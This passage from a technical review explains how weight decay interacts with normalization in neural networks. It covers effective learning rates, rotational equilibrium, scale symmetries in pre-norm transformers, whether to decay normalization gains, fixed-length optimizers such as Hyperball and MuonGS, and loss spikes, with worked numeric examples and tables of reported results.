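With ηλ = 0.00005, the learning rate grows by 0.01% per step and doubles about every 6,900 steps. Momentum makes it grow faster. For a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 with standard settings, Li and Arora calculate a growth of 48% per epoch, which multiplies the learning rate by more than 40 trillion over 80 epochs. Training would fail on such a schedule without normalization. In their experiments, networks trained with growing learning rates and no weight decay had training curves and accuracy similar to those of networks trained with ordinary schedules and weight decay. Li and Arora froze the last layer, gains and shifts, as in the digit experiments.

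The weights also grow much larger in these runs, although the functions match those of the runs with decay. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, use this to criticize complexity measures that depend on weight size. Such a measure can rise by orders of magnitude while the network's predictions, and therefore its test error, stay the same.

### Equal turning in every layer

Kosson and colleagues call the balanced state rotational equilibrium and study it separately for each layer and neuron. Under AdamW or gradient descent with momentum, all scale-invariant weight vectors settle at the same average angular step even if their gradients and lengths differ widely, so one learning rate can suit all of them.

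Adam with an L2 penalty lacks this balance, because its angular step depends on g. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, Kosson and colleagues measured angular steps that differed by a factor of about 30 between layers. Under AdamW, the layers turned at similar speeds, and accuracy was about half a percentage point higher. Making the layers turn at the same speed under Adam with an L2 penalty roughly closed the accuracy gap. Defazio independently conjectures that uneven learning across layers largely explains why AdamW works better.

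The kind of normalization also matters, because layer normalization makes only the whole weight matrix scale-invariant, so the weight vectors of different neurons can rotate at different speeds. Kosson and colleagues found that also normalizing each neuron's weights evened out these speeds and clearly improved a layer-normalized classifier.

If weight decay helps only by controlling the angular step, an optimizer that controls that step directly should not need it. Kosson and colleagues tested this with an optimizer that keeps each neuron's weight vector at its initial length and rotates it, on average, by the angle that AdamW would reach at equilibrium. The table gives the test accuracy of two image classifiers.

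| Training method | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW with weight decay | 92.2% | 72.1% |
| AdamW without weight decay | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Controlled angle, same settings | 92.4% | 71.3% |
| Controlled angle, light tuning | not needed | 72.5% |

Controlling the angle recovered the whole benefit of weight decay in both networks, though the transformer needed some tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) applies the same idea to language models with Hyperball, an optimizer that fixes the length of each weight matrix and the relative size of each step. *Muown Implicitly Performs Angular Step-size Decay* (2026) schedules the angular step directly.

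### When the learning rate changes during training

Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which moves the equilibrium. Suppose η drops from 0.1 to 0.01 while λ stays at 0.0005. The angular step immediately falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001 radian. The weights are now too long for the new balance, so they slowly shrink, and the angular step climbs back to √(2·0.01·0.0005) ≈ 0.0032. In the end, the tenfold cut has slowed learning only by a factor of √10. (One line in Li and colleagues' paper has the equilibrium rate falling as ηλ grows, but this √10, which they also derive, requires it to grow as √(ηλ).)

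Li and colleagues use this recovery to explain why the error often rises slowly after each cut in the learning rate, and why people get the best accuracy by stopping soon after the last cut. In *Weight Rescaling*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2021) found that weight decay throughout training led several image classifiers to overfit after the first cut, at epoch 60, and that switching the decay off at that point prevented this.

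When the schedule lowers η smoothly towards zero, the equilibrium length of the weights falls too. But the fraction ηλ that decay removes per step also falls, so the weights eventually shrink too slowly to stay at equilibrium. Defazio shows that this combination of schedule and decay makes the gradients grow near the end of long runs, because shorter weights have larger gradients. In one language model, the length of the gradient more than doubled.

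Defazio fixes this by lowering the decay along with the learning rate, replacing λ with λ·η/η_max, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the schedule. The equilibrium length then stays constant, and the angular step falls in proportion to η rather than √η. The next table compares the two rules for λ = 0.0005 and η_max = 0.1.

| Learning rate | Equilibrium angular step, constant decay | Steps to close most of the gap, constant decay | Equilibrium angular step, scaled decay |
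|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0032 | 50,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 500,000 | 0.0001 |

Scaled decay also approaches its equilibrium slowly at low learning rates, but this matters less because the target length no longer changes. In Defazio's ResNet-50 runs, the rule removed the sharp rise in gradients at the end of training but left a slow rise throughout training, which the theory does not explain. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* arrives at the same rule by a different argument and applies it to Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices. The paper's largest language model, with about 930 million parameters, reached the same loss in about 30% fewer steps.

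If the angular step is what matters, people could schedule it directly. To find the best schedule, Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules*, derive an upper bound on the final loss, assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped over a region of the sphere of directions. Too little total turning leaves the weights far from the minimum, and too much adds noise. For the best total, the bound is lowest when the turning rate falls almost linearly to zero. A constant turning rate gives a bound about 1.7 times as high over 20,000 steps. Real networks do not satisfy the assumption, so the result is only a guide.

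The same learning-rate schedule can produce different turning rates, depending on how the length of the weights changes. The popular warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate briefly, keeps it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. With fixed lengths, the turning rate is also constant in the middle phase, and Graldi and colleagues found that language models did worse than with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout. When the lengths were free to grow, their growth slowed the turning even while the learning rate was constant, and warmup-stable-decay did better than cosine. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) similarly reports that training with fixed lengths overtook weight decay under a cosine schedule but stayed behind it under warmup-stable-decay.

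## Which weights of a normalized transformer does a penalty still constrain?

The learning-rate account is exact only for scale-invariant weights. Most weight matrices in a language model are not scale-invariant, though theories often assume they are. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), for example, assumes that multiplying a weight matrix by a positive number leaves the loss unchanged, because normalization divides the scale out. It calls this assumption a strong idealization and lists residual connections and the last layer among the things that violate it. Whether a matrix's scale affects the loss depends on where the normalization is applied.

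### The parts of a pre-norm transformer

A transformer keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Attention and feed-forward blocks take turns reading the stream and adding their output to it, and at the end the unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. In a pre-norm transformer, the usual design, each block normalizes what it reads but leaves the stream itself as it is:

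h ← h + F(g ⊙ Norm(h)).

Here h is the stream, F is the block, Norm is RMS normalization without its gain, g is the vector of gains, and ⊙ denotes entrywise multiplication.

An attention block contains the query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V described earlier, and an output matrix W_O (the projection matrix P of the low-rank argument). The feed-forward block, or MLP, usually computes

W_D·[SiLU(W_G·x) ⊙ (W_U·x)],

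where x is the normalized reading and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The three matrices are called gate (W_G), up (W_U) and down (W_D).

In a pre-norm transformer, normalization removes the overall scale of the residual stream, but not the scale of the matrices that come after it. For example, doubling W_V doubles what the attention block adds to the stream and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

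QK-norm normalizes queries and keys after W_Q and W_K produce them. In a model that uses it, both matrices are therefore scale-invariant, usually for each attention head separately.

### Scaling the whole residual stream

Multiplying the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream, W_O and W_D in every block, by the same positive factor c leaves the network's output unchanged, though scaling just one of them generally changes it. With all of them scaled, the stream starts out c times as large. The first block computes what it did before, because Norm(c·h) = Norm(h), but its scaled W_O and W_D make its output c times as large. The stream after the block is therefore also c times the old one. The same holds for every later block, and the final normalization removes c before the unembedding.

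For example, suppose the embedding is (3, 4) and the first block adds (1, −1), so the stream becomes (4, 3). Scaling both by c = 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.4) + (0.1, −0.1) = (0.4, 0.3), which points in the same direction. Scaling only the embedding would give (0.3, 0.4) + (1, −1) = (1.3, −0.6), which points in a different direction.

Because of this symmetry, the penalty doesn't constrain the common scale of most matrices in the model. W_V and W_O affect the output only through their product, and so do W_U and W_D, so we can multiply a block's output by c by multiplying both matrices in the pair by √c. With c = 0.01, the L2 penalty on all these matrices falls to 1% of its old value and the penalty on the embeddings to 0.01%, but the function stays the same. Since c can be arbitrarily small, the smallest equivalent penalty of the whole group is zero. The embeddings and all the block outputs must be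 scaled by the same c, though, because shrinking only one block's output changes its share of the residual stream.

Liu and colleagues list the value-output product and the embeddings among the reasons why transformers are not scale-invariant. This is correct if every matrix is multiplied by the same factor c, because the attention output is then multiplied by c² and the embeddings by c. The symmetry requires different factors for different matrices.

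The small constant ε under the square root in the normalization limits how far the stream can shrink before the normalized values that layers read shrink noticeably too. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a stream whose root mean square is 1, shrinking the stream by a factor of 100 makes these values 0.5% smaller, and shrinking it by a factor of 1,000 makes them 29% smaller. The penalty can therefore come close to zero but not reach it.

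*FPTQuant* (2025), a method for running language models at low numerical precision, uses this freedom by rescaling the blocks' outputs and relying on the final normalization to remove the scale. In *Learnable Multipliers* (2026), Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues attached trainable multipliers to the matrices of language models and at first did not decay them. This freedom also let the blocks' outputs keep growing during training, and some runs ended in numerical failure. A very weak decay of 0.002 on the multipliers stopped the growth.

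### What keeps a positive price

Suppose for now that all gains are fixed at 1. Rescaling any of three kinds of matrix then still changes the function, and rescaling another matrix cannot undo the change.

The unembedding sets the size of the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. Logits of 2 and 0 give odds of about 7 to 1, and doubling them raises the odds to about 55 to 1. An L2 penalty on the unembedding therefore limits the model's confidence. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that in a small network with two scale-invariant layers and an ordinary last layer, weight decay at strengths from 0.01 to 0.1 shrank the first two layers far more than the last.

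Without QK-norm, the query-key product sets the size of the attention scores before the softmax. In this case, the L2 penalty on the query and key weights amounts to the nuclear-norm penalty derived earlier.

A penalty still constrains the gate matrix because SiLU does not scale as ReLU does. SiLU(1) is 0.73, but SiLU(2) is 1.76, well over twice as much. Velikanov and colleagues note that when the inputs to SiLU are large, the gate behaves almost like a ReLU layer, whose scale the stream's symmetry can absorb.

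### A gain and the next matrix are a pair of factors

The gains change this list. In the last step of the model, the final gain gⱼ multiplies channel j of the normalized stream, and column wⱼ of the unembedding multiplies the result. Only the product aⱼ = gⱼ·wⱼ affects the logits. The lowest L2 penalty for a given aⱼ depends on what the penalty covers:

- With the gain fixed at 1, it is ½‖aⱼ‖², as in ridge regression.
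- With equal penalties on the gain and the matrix, it is ‖aⱼ‖, by the factor rule. Summed over channels, this is a group lasso, which can make the unembedding ignore whole channels.
- With a penalty on the matrix alone, it is zero, because the gain can grow without cost while the matrix shrinks.

For a column aⱼ of length 4, the first two values are 8 and 4. In the third case, a gain of 400 and a column of length 0.01 already reduce the penalty to 0.00005.

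Every matrix that reads the residual stream comes directly after a gain. If a training recipe exempts the gains from decay, which Velikanov and colleagues describe as modern practice, the query, key and gate matrices can shrink like the unembedding while growing gains compensate, and the L2 penalty no longer excludes any function. The final gain can also compensate when the embedding and unembedding share one matrix. The nuclear-norm argument for query-key products therefore holds only if the gain before them is fixed or decayed.

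| Parameter | Freedom of scale | What an L2 penalty does |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices, with QK-norm | each scales freely | restricts no function; changes the effective learning rate |
| Query and key matrices, without QK-norm | they trade scale with each other | limits their product* |
| Value and output matrices | they trade scale with each other, and their product scales with the stream | restricts no function |
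| Up and down matrices | the same | restricts no function |
| Gate matrix | none, because of SiLU | limits how sharply the gate switches* |
| Embeddings, if separate from the unembedding | they scale with the stream | restricts no function |
| Unembedding | none | limits the logits* |
| Final gain | trades scale with the unembedding | drops channels if the penalty covers both; restricts no function if it covers only one |
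| Gains on normalized queries and keys | they trade scale with each other | limits the attention scores |
| Gain on a block's output | scales with the stream | restricts no function if the embeddings can shrink too |

*Only if the gain in front of the matrix is fixed or also decayed.

### Do gains make up for the matrices in practice?

The table describes where the lowest penalties lie, but a training run might never get near them. Several experiments suggest that gains do compensate for the matrices. Velikanov and colleagues varied the learning rate and decay of the unembedding to change its equilibrium length but not its angular step. The loss was clearly worse at extreme lengths when the final gain was frozen at 1. It hardly changed when the gain was learnable, even as a single number for all channels, because the gain grew or shrank to keep the logits at a similar size.

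An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, trained models with an optimizer that fixes the norm of each weight matrix. The learned gains shrank as they increased this norm. In a model with 600 million parameters, perplexity stayed between 15.296 and 15.329 when they increased the norm up to fivefold.

A result from Liu and colleagues is also consistent with this account, although they do not settle its cause. They compared runs whose matrices had different lengths but the same effective learning rate. The training losses differed by 0.0023 on average, by 0.0052 without QK-norm, and by 0.0184 when they also fixed the remaining gains. They found the last number surprising, since fixing the gains makes the model more scale-invariant by their definition. But a fixed gain also cannot offset a change in the length of the next matrix, which may be why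 the losses differed more.

The output and down matrices usually have no gain after them. Weight decay holds their length near its equilibrium, and Velikanov and colleagues argue that this stops the model from learning how much each block should contribute. Their multipliers free the scale of rows and columns throughout the model. In a model of about 0.5 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, the multipliers raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 30.8% to 32.0% with Adam and from 31.9% to 33.0% with Muon. So weight decay can limit a model's performance through its effect on training, even where the smallest penalty among equivalent weights is zero.

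### Which gains to decay

Implementations have long differed in whether they penalize normalization gains. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization*, note that PyTorch's weight decay covers every trainable parameter, including gains, whereas TensorFlow users rarely penalize gains. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, find the same inconsistency among language-model codebases.

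Gains make up less than 0.01% of the roughly one billion parameters in the largest dense model that Wang and colleagues trained. But when they removed all gains from a model with 120 million parameters, the final loss rose by 0.028, and it was still 0.015 higher after they retuned the learning rate. The next matrix could absorb every one of these gains, so the increase must come from training. In a simplified linear model, they prove that a gain speeds up learning. Under gradient flow, g² − ‖w‖² keeps its starting value, just as the imbalance of a ReLU neuron does. The gain starts at 1 and the weights at 0, so g² never falls below 1, and the product g·w changes at least g² times as fast as a plain weight would.

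Wang and colleagues recommend applying weight decay to a gain only if a matrix directly follows it, which excludes gains such as those on normalized queries and keys or on a block's output. If decay acts on the matrix (w) but not on the gain before it (g), the average of g² − w² rises at the rate 2λw² in their model of noisy training. The gain then grows without bound, and the loss becomes so steep that training slows or becomes unstable. Decaying both keeps the gain bounded.

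They tested the rule on a 500-million-parameter model with the Gemma architecture, which has both kinds of gain, trained with Muon on either 10 or 50 billion tokens. Decaying the gains before matrices lowered the loss, and so did exempting the other gains. They had tuned the learning rate for a run that decayed every gain, which favours decay in both comparisons, so the evidence for exempting the other gains is stronger than the evidence for decaying those before matrices.

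Their theoretical reason for the exemption is that decay on these gains restricts what the model can express. This is true for QK-norm. With heads of dimension 64 and all gains at 1, no attention score can exceed 8, and halving the query and key gains lowers this ceiling to 2. The argument is weaker for gains on a block's output, because if the embeddings are separate from the unembedding, shrinking them together with these gains leaves the function unchanged. Decay may still weaken the blocks relative to the embeddings during training, which would explain the measured benefit.

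Kim and colleagues give the opposite advice for the gain at the end of a ResNet block. They recommend decaying it because they assume that such networks train best when each block changes the residual stream only a little. Their measurements come mainly from image classifiers, so both recommendations may be right in their own settings. They also point out that some gains are scale-invariant. If a ReLU, a matrix and another batch normalization follow the gains, the second normalization removes their common scale (ignoring shifts). The effective learning rate of these gains is then η/‖g‖². In a ResNet-18, the first change in the gains' direction was almost exactly proportional to 1/‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is their starting length.

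Channel pruning is an older use of penalties on gains. Network slimming, a 2017 method for shrinking image classifiers, put an L1 penalty on the batch-normalization gains and removed the channels whose gains ended up smallest. A channel with a small gain can still be important, because the next layer may multiply it by large weights.

### An exact answer for batch-normalized ReLU networks

For networks with one hidden layer, Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks*, worked out what an L2 penalty on all parameters amounts to. A hidden neuron contributes v·ReLU(g·n + b), where n is its normalized total, g the gain, b the shift and v the outgoing weight. The incoming weights affect only n, which ignores their length, so their share of the penalty disappears. The pair (g, b) and the weight v trade scale through the ReLU, and the lowest penalty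 is

|v|·√(g² + b²).

The penalty therefore still acts as a lasso on whole neurons, as it does without normalization, but with the gain and shift in place of the incoming weights.

Ergen and colleagues prove that training such a network is equivalent to solving a convex problem with a group-lasso penalty. Because the problem is convex, it has no inferior local minima. Its data are whitened, meaning they vary equally in every direction, which removes the extra shrinkage that ridge regression applies to directions with little variation.

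If the training inputs are linearly independent, the best network needs at most two neurons, one for the positive targets and one for the negative ones, and the solution follows the soft-threshold rule. For instance, four examples might have targets 3, 4, 0 and −1, with a penalty of strength 1. This uses the paper's scaling, which divides the totals by the length of their vector instead of their standard deviation. The positive targets have length 5, so the first neuron gets strength 5 − 1 = 4 and predicts 2.4 and 3.2. The negative target has length 1, so the second neuron gets strength 1 − 1 = 0.

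Ergen and colleagues compared this kind of exact solution with gradient descent on 1,500 photographs from three classes. Computing the exact solution took 0.6 seconds and gave a lower penalized loss than gradient descent reached in about 50 minutes. But the exact solution classified only 47.7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 60.1% for gradient descent. They attribute this difference to the training path rather than the penalty, because gradient descent on the original network learns the high-variance directions of the data first and barely learns the others.

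## How well does the learning-rate account match experiments?

If weight decay helps a normalized network only by keeping the effective learning rate up, a network trained without decay at the same effective learning rate should do equally well. Researchers have run this test since 2018, first on image classifiers and later on language models.

### Early tests on image classifiers

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a 32-layer ResNet with batch normalization on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Weight decay raised its test accuracy from 73.6% to 77.7% under stochastic gradient descent. Without decay, the weights grew so much that the first layer's effective learning rate fell by a factor of ten in the first 50 epochs. With decay, the effective rate stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning-rate cuts.

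They first checked which layers needed weight decay. Only the last layer lacked batch normalization, so only there could a penalty restrict the function. Decay on that layer made little difference, and decay on the other layers produced most of the gain.

They then trained a network without decay and, after every epoch, rescaled the weights of each normalized layer to the length they had at the same epoch in the run with decay. This leaves the predictions unchanged but resets the effective learning rate, which is η/‖w‖² for gradient descent, as Hoffer and colleagues had also derived in 2018. The rescaling recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer recovered the rest.

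In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also found benefits of weight decay that this account does not cover. They used K-FAC, an optimizer that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature. In a VGG-16 without normalization, on CIFAR-10, weight decay raised accuracy from 85.6% to 89.6% with one version of K-FAC, but only from 83.2% to 84.9% with gradient descent. They give two reasons. First, they show that for linear networks, decay under another version of K-FAC amounts to a penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs. Second, K-FAC adds a constant to its curvature estimate for stability. Without decay, the weights can grow until this constant outweighs the curvature, and K-FAC then behaves like an optimizer that ignores curvature. The learning-rate explanation was therefore limited from the start to normalized layers trained with gradient descent or Adam.

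In 2024, D'Angelo and colleagues applied the matching test to language models. According to Liu and colleagues, D'Angelo's group adjusted the learning rate in runs without weight decay to match the effective learning rate of runs with weight decay, and the losses were roughly the same.

### Matching language-model runs

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the losses of training runs agree when the runs follow the same schedule for AdamW's effective learning rate, η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the length of a weight matrix. They produced this schedule in several ways. If a reference run has a learning rate of 0.001 and a matrix of length 50 at some step, the ratio is 0.00002. A second run with a learning rate of 0.002 has the same ratio if its matrix has length 100, so the procedure rescales the matrix to that length after the optimizer's step.

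In the main experiments, the reference run's learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup and fell at the end. In the other runs, the learning rate rose steadily, fell steadily or followed a sine wave, and the lengths changed along with it. All runs in a comparison shared the same starting weights and order of training data. Liu and colleagues smoothed the losses and averaged their absolute difference from the reference run's loss over all steps after warmup.

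| Comparison | Average gap in training loss |
|---|---|
| Llama architecture, 124 million parameters, AdamW | 0.0018 to 0.0026 |
| The same model with Muon | 0.0013 to 0.0025 |
| The same model with Signum, which uses only the signs of averaged gradients | 0.0016 to 0.0049 |
| Llama architecture, about 1 billion parameters | 0.0020 |
| Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, 586 million parameters | 0.0030 to 0.0041 |
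| Same settings, different starting weights | 0.0111 |
| Same settings, different data order | 0.0162 |

Across 26 comparisons, covering three text collections and several architectures, the median loss gap was 0.0025, equivalent to a change in perplexity of about 0.25%, and the largest was below 0.005. In the 124-million-parameter model, large changes to the learning rate and weight length affected the loss less than changing the random seed did, as long as the ratio of learning rate to weight length stayed the same.

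These runs controlled the lengths artificially. To test weight decay itself, Liu and colleagues recorded the effective learning rate of an AdamW run with λ = 0.1. They then trained a model without decay, letting its weights grow freely and adjusting only its learning rate so that the effective learning rate followed the recorded values. Its loss stayed within 0.0048 of the first run's on average. The learning rate had to rise to about 0.04 before its final decline to compensate for the growing weights. This resembles the exponentially growing schedules that Li and Arora proved equivalent to weight decay under exact scale invariance. Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, matching a run without decay by adjusting the learning rate of a run with decay.

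The same account explains why weight decay often seems to hurt at first. In many language-model runs, the loss with weight decay starts higher and drops below the loss without it only near the end of training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the higher effective learning rate, which makes the model learn faster but also adds more noise to the weights. The noise hides the progress until the learning rate falls.

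If this is right, decay needs a long enough final phase to show its benefit. In a test with a 135-million-parameter model, the run with λ = 0.1 was still behind the run without decay at the end of training when the learning rate fell only during the last 10%. It overtook that run when the learning rate fell during the last 30%. Another experiment kept the weights about as small as strong decay would for most of the run, then let them grow faster late in training. The final loss was lower than with weight decay, so the benefit did not come from keeping the weights small throughout.

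They also fitted a formula that predicts a whole loss curve from its learning-rate schedule. For new runs with and without weight decay, the formula had an error of 0.0133 using the effective learning rate and 0.0239 using the ordinary one. For runs with fixed weight lengths, which they had left out of the fit, the errors were 0.0212 using the effective rate and 0.2508 using the ordinary one. This twelvefold difference exaggerates the effective rate's advantage, because the learning rate of a fixed-length optimizer sets a relative step and is not in the same units as an ordinary learning rate.

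### Why exact scale invariance is not the whole explanation

The close match is surprising because transformers are not scale-invariant as a whole. If scale invariance alone explained the match, making the model more scale-invariant should improve it. Only one of the two normalization changes described earlier fits this prediction. Removing QK-norm makes the model less scale-invariant, and the average gap rose from 0.0023 to 0.0052, as expected. Fixing the remaining gains as well makes the model more scale-invariant, but the gap rose to 0.0184, which is larger than the gap between random seeds.

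The order was the same in a small vision transformer, with gaps of 0.0032, 0.0039 and 0.0065. When only the learning rate was adjusted and the weight lengths evolved freely, fixing the gains also widened the gap to about 0.01.

If trainable gains normally offset changes in the matrices, as suggested earlier, they should need time to do so, and another experiment fits this. Liu and colleagues made the learning rate and the weight lengths oscillate together, keeping their ratio constant. The gap was 0.0028 with two oscillations over the run and 0.0075 with 32. The differences in loss rose and fell with the imposed oscillation, as expected if the rest of the network could adjust to slow changes but not fast ones. Liu and colleagues also suspect that compensation is delayed but do not settle on a mechanism.

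Momentum is a further complication, even in a network that is exactly scale-invariant. Longer weights have smaller gradients, so an optimizer that averages recent gradients weights them differently when the length changes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, work out the correction. One run keeps its weights at a fixed length R while the algorithm keeps track of the length s that they would have reached under an ordinary optimizer. It multiplies each gradient by R/s before averaging and sets the relative step to the ordinary run's value,

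η‖u‖/((1 − ηλ)·s),

where u is the optimizer's update. They prove that the weights of the two runs then point in the same direction at every step, so both runs compute the same functions. In a language model that they had modified to be strictly scale-invariant, the loss curves almost coincided.

For ordinary transformers, the extended method scales the weights from length R back to length s before computing each gradient. This reproduces the ordinary optimizer by construction, so matching results are not evidence that the length is irrelevant. Liu and colleagues' adjustments are a better test because their models actually run with different weight lengths.

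### Fixing the length of the weights

Hyperball, the fixed-length optimizer from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, wraps around an existing optimizer such as Adam or Muon. For each attention and feed-forward matrix it

1. stores the starting length R;
2. takes the optimizer's update u and scales it to length ηR;
3. subtracts this from the weights and rescales the result to length R.

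For example, take the weights (3, 4), with R = 5, a learning rate of 0.1 and an update in the direction (0.8, −0.6). The step has length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, however long the update is, and leads to (2.6, 4.3), whose length is 5.02. Rescaling to length 5 gives (2.59, 4.28). The weights have turned by 0.0997 radian, almost exactly the learning rate.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that weight decay has no first-order effect when the weights are restored to a fixed length after each step. Shrinking the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ before the step and then restoring their length is the same as dividing the learning rate by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this raises the learning rate by about 0.1%.

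*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* tests Hyperball on models with 1.2 billion parameters. It fits a curve of AdamW's final loss against the number of training tokens and uses it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each method. AdamW would need 20–30% more tokens than Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more than Muon with weight decay. The abstract describes the 20–30% as a speedup "over weight decay baselines", but the baseline here is AdamW. The same figures imply that Muon needs roughly 8–15% fewer tokens with Hyperball than with weight decay.

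In a public speed competition for small language models, the gain over well-tuned weight decay appears even smaller. Muon reached the target loss in 3,325 steps with either Hyperball or tuned weight decay, though Hyperball's loss was slightly lower (3.2782 against 3.2790). Adam took 4,875 steps with Hyperball, compared with 5,625 for AdamW, but the AdamW figure comes from a single run. In a test with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but both runs used hand-picked settings, and they differed in optimizer as well as in how they controlled the weight lengths.

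Hyperball's better results are consistent with the learning-rate account. Liu and colleagues recorded the effective learning rate of a run that used Muon with Hyperball, then reproduced it in a run that used Muon with weight decay by changing only the learning rate. After a brief disturbance at the start, the average gap in loss was 0.0012. It was 0.0025 when they matched Hyperball to weight decay instead. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a language model cheaply, also found that matching the effective learning rates of the two methods aligned their validation losses.

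Comparisons between optimizers can go wrong if they match only the nominal learning-rate schedules. Yuan and colleagues used a schedule that ended at one tenth of its peak. With Hyperball, the effective learning rate also ended at one tenth of its peak, but with ordinary Muon it ended at 0.047 of its peak on average. Muon with Hyperball still did better after they corrected for this difference in the endpoints. Ordinary Muon gained the same advantage when they gave it Hyperball's full schedule of effective learning rates.

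### Does a fixed length make the learning rate easier to choose?

Since Hyperball's learning rate sets the relative step, the best value might carry over from small models to large ones. The Hyperball paper tested this with 10 billion training tokens per run. For networks with 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. Hyperball's best learning rate also varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differed by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, so the best value moved by only one grid step.

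*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* disputes an earlier claim that fixing the lengths automatically gives this transfer across depth. In a residual network, every layer's change adds to the residual stream, so a deeper network's output can change more per step even if each matrix turns by the same angle. If the network has L layers and multiplies each block's output by 1/√L, a common way to keep deep networks stable, a relative step η in every layer can change the output by an amount proportional to L·(1/√L)·η = √L·η. To keep this change constant, η must fall as 1/√L. The argument bounds the worst case, in which the changes in all layers add up. This may be why the Hyperball experiments still found little drift.

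The best learning rate also depends on the number of training tokens. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* found that, for models with 208 million parameters trained on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens, it fell as the number of tokens to the power −0.32. At that rate, sixteen times as many tokens call for a learning rate about 0.41 times as high. Fixing the weights' lengths removes the need to tune weight decay, but not the need to choose a schedule.

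### Letting the weights grow slowly

Removing all growth may also be more control than training needs. The formula η/‖W‖ ignores the angle between the update and the weights. The current gradient of scale-invariant weights is perpendicular to them, but an update from Muon or from momentum need not be. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, give the exact angle φ of a step U:

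tan φ = η‖U‖·√(1 − c²) / ((1 − ηλ)‖W‖ − ηc‖U‖).

Here c is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the update. A negative c means that subtracting the update lengthens the weights.

Without decay, a step with η‖U‖/‖W‖ = 0.01 and c = −0.1 turns the weights by 0.00994 radian instead of 0.01, a difference of 0.6%, but it also lengthens them by about 0.1%. If the updates keep the same length and the same c, the weights double in length in roughly 1,000 steps, which halves the effective learning rate. Xiao and colleagues likewise measured only a small direct effect of c on the turning angle once training had settled. When they held the learning rate constant, the effective rate fell quickly under Muon with weight decay as the weights grew, but stayed almost constant under Hyperball. They conclude that the two methods differ mainly in how the effective step changes over time.

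Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, remove only the part of each Muon update that points along the weights. The update is then perpendicular to the weights, like the gradient in plain gradient descent, so each step adds only η²‖U‖² to their squared length. With this change, the weights in the example take about 30,000 steps to double in length. They judge such methods by the sum of the effective learning rates over a run, because this sum limits how far the weights can move relative to their length. At a constant learning rate, plain Muon's weights can grow in proportion to the number of steps T, and the sum then grows only like log T. The sum grows at least in proportion to T with weight decay or a fixed length, and at least as fast as √T with MuonGS.

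This also explains why a higher constant learning rate cannot replace weight decay under Muon. A higher rate makes the weights grow faster too. In a 160-million-parameter model trained for 20,000 steps, raising the learning rate 16-fold without decay increased the sum only from 0.165 to 0.190. The best runs with decay had sums between 0.3 and 0.4 and perplexities of about 22.0, compared with 22.49 for the best run without decay. Liu and colleagues' run without decay could imitate weight decay because its learning rate kept rising.

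In models with 160 and 400 million parameters, MuonGS reached lower perplexity than Muon with Hyperball in long training runs. Glentis and colleagues estimate that Hyperball would need up to about 15% more tokens to match it. The weights grow slowly under MuonGS, which makes the effective learning rate decline further, and this may explain its whole advantage. The height of the learning rate was tuned for each method, but the schedule had the same shape for both, so a steeper schedule might give Hyperball the same gain.

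### Loss spikes

Strong weight decay can also destabilize training. *Weight-norm Criticality* reports that in a 187-million-parameter transformer, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1 made loss spikes more frequent. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, stronger decay caused spikes with batch or layer normalization but not without normalization.

The explanation uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes. Halving scale-invariant weights doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature, because the same change of direction now fits into half the distance. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. If ρ is the curvature at length 1, the curvature at length ‖w‖ is ρ/‖w‖², and stability requires

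ηρ/‖w‖² ≤ 2, or ‖w‖ ≥ √(ηρ/2).

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 20, the weights must have length at least 1. The paper uses a closely related limit, based on the curvature in the direction of the gradient, to predict spikes. In small normalized networks, the spikes coincided with periods when the length of the weights stayed below this limit. The analysis excluded brief crossings, which often had no visible effect.

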